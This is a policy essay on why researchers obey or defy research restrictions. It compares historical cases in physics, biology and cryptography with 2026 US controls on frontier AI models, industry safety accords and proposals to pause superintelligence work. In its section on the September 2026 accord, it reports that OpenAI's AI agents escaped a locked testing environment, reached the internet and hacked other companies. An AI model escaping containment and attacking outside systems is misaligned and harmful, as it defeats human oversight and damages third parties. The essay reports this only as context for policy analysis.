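Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though this meant refusing more harmless requests.

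Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both the tests and the account of the agency's opinion come from the company. However, other laboratories could easily repeat the comparison with weaker models, which makes it more credible than an assurance alone.

The government eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let a group of approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access returned the next day. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the government's letter ending the restriction was based on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

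The 2023 pledges had covered some of the same issues, but companies faced no penalty for breaking them. After June 2026, a company had reason to think that breaking a promise could get its product taken off the market.

Commentators disagreed about the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary system and doubted that the model had frightened officials. It noted that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. The timing fits the feud as a motive, but it also fits the official explanation, since the Amazon report existed and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

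The order did not forbid Anthropic from developing models, but its clause about foreign employees could have badly disrupted research, because much of the industry's technical staff comes from abroad. Anthropic did not explain in either of its statements how it handled its foreign employees during the 18 days.

### GPT-5.6 and the "voluntary" release

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

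OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies the next day. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company said it went along because this was the quickest way to a broad release.

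CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general sale on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

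The official was right about the text of the order. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. Critics say the distinction means little in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described it as voluntary "in name only" and added that officials had reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

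The critics have the stronger argument in the case of GPT-5.6. OpenAI received its request 13 days after a competitor's best products became unavailable in a single evening, and the same department could have sent OpenAI the same letter. The cryptographers who accepted voluntary review in 1981 were in a similar position, except that they knew they could refuse. No company has yet refused a request like OpenAI's, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

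### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next set of promises partly addressed such failures.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating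 ambition* (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force added dates on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

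| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A publicly announced plan, with a timetable, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| If possible, a first check by independent directors on whether the company is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

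The White House said in a statement that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so compliance could not yet be measured. The promises are more precise than those of 2023, since a company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five dated steps requires a company to publish what the auditor finds, and the company's own board will judge whether it has complied. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing, but the December timetable does not include such a report.

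### Employees and resignations

Some of the strongest calls for restriction have come from inside the companies. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

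On 28 July 2026, employees of the main AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

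The 2023 letter asked companies to stop some of their work immediately, whereas the 2026 letter asked a government to make it possible to stop later. Because the 2026 request was addressed to a government, no company could violate it, and employees could sign without changing what they did the next day. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. It said in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that development might one day go so fast that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so.

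One could object that Amodei and Pachocki are senior enough to slow their own laboratories now, but the reply is that a company that slows down alone lets its competitors overtake it. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each does better individually by carrying on. Frédéric Joliot-Curie gave Szilard a similar answer in 1939, when he accepted secrecy in principle provided that every laboratory joined. The argument may well be sincere, but it also lets a company support restraint in public while giving up nothing. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company is sincere only if governments build the tools and the company then has to decide whether to accept them.

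Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported in its newsletter that public attention to the risks then surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson was well placed to judge these internal decisions, but neither he nor OpenAI was a neutral source.

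On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, went further and urged others to follow. His essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* addressed the staff most likely to have signed the July letter. Staff who leave give up their salaries and any say in how the next model is built, and their employers can replace them, but those who stay help to build the systems that worry them.

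## What separates compliance from defiance across the cases

The leading AI companies ignored a request to pause in 2023, but in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models on the evening an order arrived. Mostly the same people ran these companies in both years, so the type of restriction probably explains more of the difference than their characters do. The table lists the main features of each case and splits a case where the restriction changed. Its third column is based on researchers' public statements.

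| Case | Restriction and who imposed it | Did researchers believe in the risk? | Penalty | Reward for going ahead | Could the work move? | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Voluntary secrecy, proposed by Szilard and friends | Divided | None | Priority, money for nuclear power | Yes, to a foreign journal | Paris published, then Columbia |
| Fission, from 1940 | Voluntary review by Breit's committee | Mostly, once war began | None | Small, since papers kept their dates | Hardly | Compliance |
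| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Voluntary moratorium by Berg's committee | Many did | Colleagues' disapproval | Priority | No, the request was worldwide | Compliance |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Funding condition by NIH | Fewer each year | Loss of grants | Priority, patents | Yes, to companies or Britain | Compliance, with a hidden breach at UCSF |
| Martin Cline, 1980 | Human-subjects rules and NIH guidelines | His reviewers did | Loss of grants | Fame | Yes, but the rules followed him | Evasion |
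| He Jiankui, 2018 | Chinese health ministry standard | He Jiankui said so himself | Unclear beforehand, then prison | Fame | Perhaps, to Thailand | Evasion |
| Cryptography, 1977–1982 | Export law and secrecy orders, then voluntary review, sought by the NSA | Mostly not | Prosecution, in theory | Academic credit | Hardly | Protest, then cooperation |
| Encryption software, 1991–2000 | Export control by the US government | Few did | Up to ten years in prison | Foreign sales | Yes, to foreign developers | Companies complied; a few people published or sued |
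| Embryo research money, from 1980 | Funding condition by Congress and presidents | The dispute was moral | Loss of federal grants | Priority, new treatments | Yes, to private or state money | Relocation |
| Embryos past day 14 | Law in Britain, guidelines in the United States | The dispute was moral | Up to ten years in Britain | New knowledge | Yes, to private American laboratories | Compliance |
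| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Voluntary moratorium by the researchers | They called it a "perceived fear" | None | Small, since the main papers were written | Hardly | Compliance |
| Bird flu paper, 2012 | Export control by the Dutch government | Ron Fouchier thought publishing was justified | Up to six years in prison | A paper in *Science* | No | Compliance under protest |
| Gain-of-function, from 2014 | Funding condition by the US government | Divided | Loss of funding | Continued grants | Yes, to private money | Compliance, some reclassification |
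| Chips for China, from 2022 | Export control by the US government | Nobody asked the Chinese developers | Prison for smugglers | Stronger models | Partly, to rented data centres | Redesign, some smuggling |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Request by a non-profit | Divided | None | A lead over rivals | No need | Companies ignored it |
| AI models, 2026 | Export control and official requests by the US government | Anthropic disputed it | Criminal penalties, lost sales | Sales | No | Compliance under protest |

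The table supports only rough conclusions. There are nine cases and at least eight candidate explanations, and several often apply to the same case. For instance, the war that convinced American physicists of the danger in 1940 also silenced their French rivals. The cases are mostly American and controversial, so the table misses rules that scientists obeyed without controversy. A single counterexample can still show that a factor is unnecessary or insufficient, but the cases cannot show how much each factor adds.

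### Belief in the hazard and a part in writing the rule

Belief in the danger only partly explains who complied. Paul Berg gave up an experiment after colleagues persuaded him that it might be hazardous. But Charles Thomas obeyed the recombinant DNA guidelines while calling the hazards imaginary, and software companies weakened their products for years without accepting the NSA's reasons. He Jiankui publicly warned of the danger and went ahead anyway.

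Who makes the request seems to matter more. Leading researchers in the field called for the pauses of 1974 and 2012 and committed to observing them. The two requests that laboratories turned down, in 1939 and 2023, came from people with less standing among those laboratories.

Whether researchers helped to write a rule does not always predict whether they follow it. A committee chaired by a philosopher proposed Britain's 14-day limit, and embryologists have kept to it. Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter, yet the forbidden plasmid at UCSF came from his laboratory. People who help to write a rule also learn how to argue that their work satisfies it. Fouchier, for example, had advised on a Dutch biosecurity code and satisfied himself that his experiment complied with it.

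Outside reviewers can have authority as well. Cook-Deegan reports that LeRoy Walters, the bioethicist who chaired NIH's working group on gene therapy, explained how national review could stand up to the field's best-known scientists. The committee met in public, rotated its members, often revised its questions and chose experts who were not direct competitors of the applicant. Cline's local committee, by contrast, had to judge one of its own university's prominent doctors.

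### Clear wording and rules that change

Researchers have generally obeyed limits that anybody can check by counting, such as the age of an embryo in days or the length of an encryption key in bits. But people who know exactly where a limit lies tend to build right up to it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China, so whoever writes the limit has to choose the right thing to count.

People have read vague restrictions narrowly or broadly, depending on what they had to lose. EcoHealth Alliance, which stood to lose money, read the 2014 pause narrowly, while NIH's leaders, who risked disobeying the president, read the 2025 order broadly. Clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance either. Cline and He Jiankui both went ahead knowing they lacked permission.

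One of the main arguments against banning research by statute is that legislators find it hard to write clear wording. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, members of at least 26 American state legislatures introduced bills to ban human cloning, which together defined it in at least 14 ways. Bills in five states defined cloning as growing a human being, by asexual reproduction, from the cells of a genetically identical one. That wording arguably covered identical twins but missed the technique that had produced Dolly. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, banned growing certain genetically modified organisms with a measure that described DNA as a protein.

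Statutes are also slow to change. A 1958 American law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but the courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the law until 1996. NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines much faster. But flexibility is not essential for compliance, since scientists have mostly obeyed Britain's limit on embryo research and the American ban on funding it, although both have stood for decades.

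Critics of statutory bans usually prefer professional codes, partly because a scientist can escape a national law by moving but can't escape a bad reputation that way. The Rockefeller team's conduct supports this view, since it stopped its embryo cultures before day 14 under guidelines alone. Cline's case does too. Cook-Deegan wrote that nearly all molecular biologists would recognise Cline's name more than fifteen years later, and considered this a fitting penalty for someone who had probably wanted fame. The UCSF breach gives the view less support, because the scientists who concealed it suffered little at the time.

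### Detection, rivals and ways out

Researchers have usually obeyed when breaking the rule was bound to be public. Fouchier could not publish a paper secretly, and Anthropic could not have kept serving customers without officials noticing. But the risk of discovery does little to deter someone who expects applause, as He Jiankui did. It should matter more to people who benefit only while nobody knows, like the scientists at UCSF, but enforcers have seldom found breaches on their own. Reporters or rumours exposed Cline, He Jiankui and the UCSF scientists.

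In most of the breaches, researchers were competing for priority. Cook-Deegan contrasts the quarterly meetings of NIH's advisory committee with the hourly pace of the race for the insulin gene. But Genentech and Walter Gilbert's team, UCSF's rivals in that race, found ways to stay within the rules. The two groups competing to grow embryos for longer in 2016 both stopped before the time limit. Competition makes researchers look for the fastest way to a result, and most have chosen one within the rules when they could find it.

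Private money and permissive countries provide such routes, and they may prevent defiance by making it unnecessary. Decades of American bans on funding embryo research led to almost no known violations apart from the disputed case of Mark Hughes. But a rule that leaves these routes open stops much less research. Cook-Deegan points out that a ban on federal funding would be useless if the purpose of a cloning ban were to stop "an egocentric billionaire". He also describes a British woman who wanted to conceive with sperm taken from her comatose husband, who could not give the written consent that British law required. The sperm was exported to another EU country.

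Governments have had trouble working together to close these routes. Every country that took a position at the United Nations wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but the effort stalled because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. Some researchers comply even when they have a way out. Privately funded American embryologists, for example, have kept to the 14-day limit.

A government can enforce a rule on people who reject it when their work depends on scarce equipment. Chinese developers never agreed to the American chip controls, but they still had to use slower chips, rent computing abroad or buy from smugglers. Philip Zimmermann's program needed no special equipment, and the government could not recall it after a friend posted it. He Jiankui's case falls in between. CRISPR is cheap, but he also needed a fertility clinic, and he deceived its doctors to get their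 help.

Universities, publishers and companies that needed licences, grants or customers nearly always obeyed restrictions while arguing against them. People who knowingly broke a rule usually acted alone or with a few colleagues. Cook-Deegan concludes that moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals." UCSF is a partial exception, because the head of the department took part in the concealment.

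### Respect, deterrence and legitimacy

Cook-Deegan writes that "there are limits to the respect scientists will accord a research constraint". He argues that scientists reach those limits when they believe strongly in the knowledge they could gain. He thinks biologists would have broken the recombinant DNA guidelines more than twice if NIH had made them more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. He compares the guidelines to a motor race, in which drivers will hold position for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

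This is a guess about what would have happened, and other cases only partly support it. The encryption export rules were burdensome and inflexible, and many engineers thought them pointless, yet most companies obeyed them for a decade. Cook-Deegan himself reports that many scientists considered the embryo funding ban unwise but obeyed it out of respect for Congress and probably for fear of harming their other research. Researchers who lose respect for a rule seem to look first for other money, a definition that exempts their work, or a lawyer. They less often violate the rule, openly or secretly, and are more likely to do so when those alternatives are missing or slow.

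In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught discourages crime much more than the severity of the punishment. The long prison sentences in the table were mostly theoretical, which fits this finding. Nobody prosecuted Zimmermann or Fouchier. Software companies, by contrast, had to return to the same officials for every new product, so they could be almost certain that defiance would have consequences. Nagin's evidence comes mainly from policing and ordinary crime, however, so it may apply less well to researchers, who usually want to publish their work.

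The psychologist Tom Tyler emphasised legitimacy instead. In the 1980s he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people who thought the authorities fair and entitled to obedience broke fewer laws, and that these beliefs mattered more than their estimate of the risk of being caught. The history of research on human subjects fits his view. Cook-Deegan says that respect for those rules "runs strong and deep" because they rest on principles that scientists understood even before the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors. Two generations of researchers have grown up with the rules and forgo many experiments that could produce interesting data.

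Neither legitimacy nor deterrence explains every case. Legitimacy helps explain why biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium even though nobody inspected their laboratories, but it cannot explain why companies obeyed export rules they despised. Deterrence explains the companies' compliance better, if the government controls something they need.

### What scientists say about their own conduct

The best numerical test of both ideas comes from a related problem, research fraud and sloppiness. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey emailed to academic researchers across the Netherlands, which 6,813 completed. The questions on fabricating and falsifying data used a method that mixes chance into each answer, so that a "yes" cannot incriminate the respondent. An estimated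 8.3 per cent had done at least one of these things in the previous three years.

Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misbehaviour had lower odds of having fabricated or falsified data, by a little over a third for each standard deviation on that scale. Stronger belief in scientific norms was associated with odds about a fifth lower, although this result was only just statistically significant. Pressure to publish had no clear link with fabrication, but it was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of frequent lesser lapses, such as poor record-keeping or selective citation. Researchers who thought their institutions treated them fairly had slightly lower odds of those lapses. The link between expected detection and less fabrication may partly arise because honest people have more faith in reviewers. The response rate was also low, at about a fifth of those invited at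 the institutions where the team could calculate it.

In 2002 Brian Martinson and two colleagues sent early- and mid-career scientists with NIH funding a questionnaire that asked directly about rules, and 3,247 replied, roughly 40 per cent. According to *Naughty Scientists* (Dagani, 2005), a third admitted to at least one of ten behaviours that university compliance officers considered punishable. Only 0.3 per cent, about ten people, said they had ignored major rules protecting human subjects. But nearly 8 per cent, about 250 people, had got round requirements they judged minor, according to an Associated Press report carried by ENN, an environmental news site.

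Those 250 scientists decided for themselves which requirements were minor, much as EcoHealth judged whether the pause covered its work. The survey probably understates serious violations, because the worst offenders had most reason not to reply. Critics found several questions vague enough to cover innocent conduct, so the survey may overstate some other behaviours. *How many scientists fabricate and falsify research?*, a pooled analysis of earlier surveys, found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted altering or inventing results, while about 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had. Several people can report the same colleague, so the true rate may lie between the two figures.

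Surveys from other countries suggest that compliance varies a great deal with local enforcement. In *Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan*, 594 of 654 respondents (91 per cent) said they had at least once done a study on people without ethics approval. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* found that 17.2 per cent of 244 staff at an Ethiopian university had failed to obtain proper consent. These percentages are not directly comparable with Martinson's because the questions and time periods differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between Pakistan and the United States.

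Many researchers also do not know which rules apply to them. *Researchers on research integrity* reports that 38 per cent of nearly 48,000 American and European researchers could not say whether their institution had a written policy on research integrity.

Scientists distinguish sharply between limits on how they work and limits on what they may find out. Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 academics, most of them at leading American universities. Thirty-six said a journal should reject a paper whose authors collected the data unethically, but 37 said it should not reject a paper because its results clashed with society's norms. The academics were more divided on whether society may limit what scientists study and how, with 23 in favour and 15 against.

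Bloche (2003), in *Rogue Science*, gives a historical reason for this attitude. Medicine has limited how doctors may use their skills for more than two thousand years, while the norms of science have dealt with honest reporting and sound method. The governments that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 rejected a Soviet proposal to tie science to goals such as peace and progress, because a state could use such goals to control science.

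The distinction matches much of the historical record. Biologists accepted containment levels and consent forms as part of doing the work properly, but physicists in 1939, cryptographers in 1977 and Fouchier in 2012 openly disputed attempts to control what they published. War changed the physicists' minds about secrecy. Scientists' tolerance for unwelcome findings has limits. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9 to 25 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings.

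The threat of controversy may restrain more research than written rules do. Half of Kempner's 41 interviewees felt constrained by formal limits and even more by unspoken ones, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005) reports that 42 per cent said critics had targeted their work. Several had chosen to study yeast or mice instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights groups.

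Kempner later surveyed 82 scientists whose grants politicians had attacked, looking for traits that separated those who censored themselves from those whom the attack had made more determined. She found no difference by seniority, tenure, gender or discipline, though the sample was small. About a tenth said the controversy had strengthened their commitment, but they too altered their applications. All but eight of the 82 had applied to NIH again, and those she interviewed said only federal grants could pay for large projects. Their dependence on one funder probably affected their responses more than their opinions did.

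### Why secrecy is harder to keep than a safety rule

A simple calculation shows how the number of laboratories affects a pact. Suppose that n groups agree to a restriction and that each independently breaks it with probability q. One group keeps to it with probability 1 − q, so all of them do with probability:

(1 − q)^n

If each group has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a pact, a pact of five groups holds with probability 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. With 50 equally trustworthy groups, the probability falls to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. To give 50 groups the same 77 per cent chance as five, each group's chance of breaking the pact would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.

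A pact to keep a secret usually fails completely once someone breaks it. When the Paris group published its neutron count, everyone had it. When one group breaks a safety rule, it adds some risk, but the other groups' restraint still reduces the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory that ignores a safety rule has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious accident. If all 50 laboratories ignored it, the chance of at least one accident would be about 4.9 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance of ignoring it, two or three would do so on average, and the chance of an accident would be about 0.25 per cent. The rule would remove about 95 per cent of the danger, even though there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one laboratory broke it. The UCSF breach therefore did not make the guidelines worthless.

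The assumption that groups decide independently is unrealistic, because laboratories hear the same rumours and face the same events. Two UCSF researchers used the forbidden plasmid after the same telephone message, and the outbreak of war changed the minds of many physicists at once. If all 50 groups always acted alike, the pact would hold with probability 95 per cent, the same as for one group. If they only tended to act alike, the probability would be between 8 and 95 per cent.

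Groups also react to one another. Columbia published soon after Paris refused to stop. Such imitation matters little for a secret, because the first breach has already revealed it, but it can remove most of the protection a safety rule provides. If any breach led all 50 laboratories to abandon the rule, the chance of an accident in the example would rise from 0.25 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, almost as high as with no rule. Visibly punishing a violator can therefore be worthwhile even when the violation did no harm, because it discourages others from following.

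Each group that joins a pact makes a breach more likely, but limiting membership conflicts with Frédéric Joliot-Curie's condition that every likely competitor should join. Any laboratory left out gives the members a reason to quit.

Gregory Breit's committee partly solved the problem by adding a second check. If editors and reviewers had stopped nine out of ten papers that authors should have withheld, each group's chance of a breach would have fallen from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and there would have been a 78 per cent chance that all 50 groups kept the secret. This works only if authors send their papers to a participating journal, as most American physicists did in 1940.

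## What the record implies for restrictions on frontier AI research

Three current proposals would go further than any restriction American AI companies have faced. Two members of Congress want a criminal ban, the head of Anthropic wants a law that would slow the use of AI to build better AI, and researchers at a non-profit have drafted a treaty that would outlaw some AI research worldwide.

### The three proposals

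Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban the development and deployment of such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

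The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in Reason, it would ban developing, possessing, funding or using a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In November Casar also suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones.

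Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.

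Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects that wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The estimate is very uncertain and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed a training run. Lifland calculates that this six-week delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

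The treaty is much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards human extinction as a plausible result of building such systems. The treaty would measure each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

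- Above 10^24 operations, nobody could train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they would need neither.

Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. An unmonitored group with 16 H100s would need roughly two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, if each chip manages about 10^15 useful operations a second.

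The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computing would fail without it. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the number of years t until an unmonitored run could match a run at the 10^24 limit is given by:

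3^t = 10^24 ÷ 10^22 = 100, so t ≈ 4.2

A single discovery could shorten that time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

### What would help a restriction to hold

Few companies build frontier models. Six signed the White House accord in September 2026, and a few Chinese developers are some months behind. Small groups can watch one another. Companies that need customers, chips and licences have nearly always obeyed restrictions while arguing against them.

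Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few manufacturers make them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using supply records, electricity use and intelligence work. But finding a data centre does not reveal what it is doing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that people recognise a nuclear power station early in construction, whereas a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine. The treaty would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

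Many of the people who would have to obey the restrictions say they believe the danger is real. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders bill and thinks "an existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome on the current path. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

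However, He Jiankui also warned of the danger before going ahead. A researcher who fears superintelligence may also decide it is safest to build it before somebody less careful does. Amodei believes the risks are serious, but one reason he gives for not stopping is the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Leo Szilard felt both the fear and the need to get there first in 1940, when he urged physicists to keep quiet while pressing the government to support the same research.

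### What would work against it

The rewards of frontier AI research are far larger than in any earlier case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company currently ahead. Large rewards pay for lawyers, lobbyists and engineers who can look for a legal way around restrictions. They do not make open defiance likely, because a company that earns billions from a product can lose that income in an evening, as Anthropic found in June.

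Rival states are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone might gain a couple of years before someone else did. Some people say America's short lead leaves no time for restrictions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that so brief a lead is not worth giving up safety rules for, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Lifland thinks that safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. Abiri's argument is a good answer to people who would abolish all oversight to stay ahead, but it does not help the case for one country stopping alone for a decade.

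There is no agreement on what to forbid. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, models might one day build their successors without human involvement. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research. But the sponsors of the Sanders bill say existing models can automate such work, so by their account the bill would outlaw products people use every day.

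The waiting period raises a similar question about what counts as a "significantly" better model. A company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them qualified, much as Nvidia did with its chips for China.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) draws on a study of the computing power researchers needed to develop the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less than the power of eight H100 chips. The 2025 treaty would let people keep twice that amount outside monitored sites, so someone could run these experiments entirely on chips that inspectors had no reason to visit. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, so a secret group would eventually need a large cluster to find out which of its discoveries worked at scale.

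### How inspectors might check

Scher lists 28 measures, some of which would help to prevent violations without detecting any. The table groups them by their targets.

| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Laboratories that declare themselves | AI tools that scan code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, review before publication | Staff may do forbidden work elsewhere |
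| Chips that inspectors know about | Reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods, scanning what users ask AI models to do | They miss hidden chips |
| The spread of know-how | Protecting algorithms and model weights, limiting models that can do AI research | An algorithm can be a small idea that is easy to leak |

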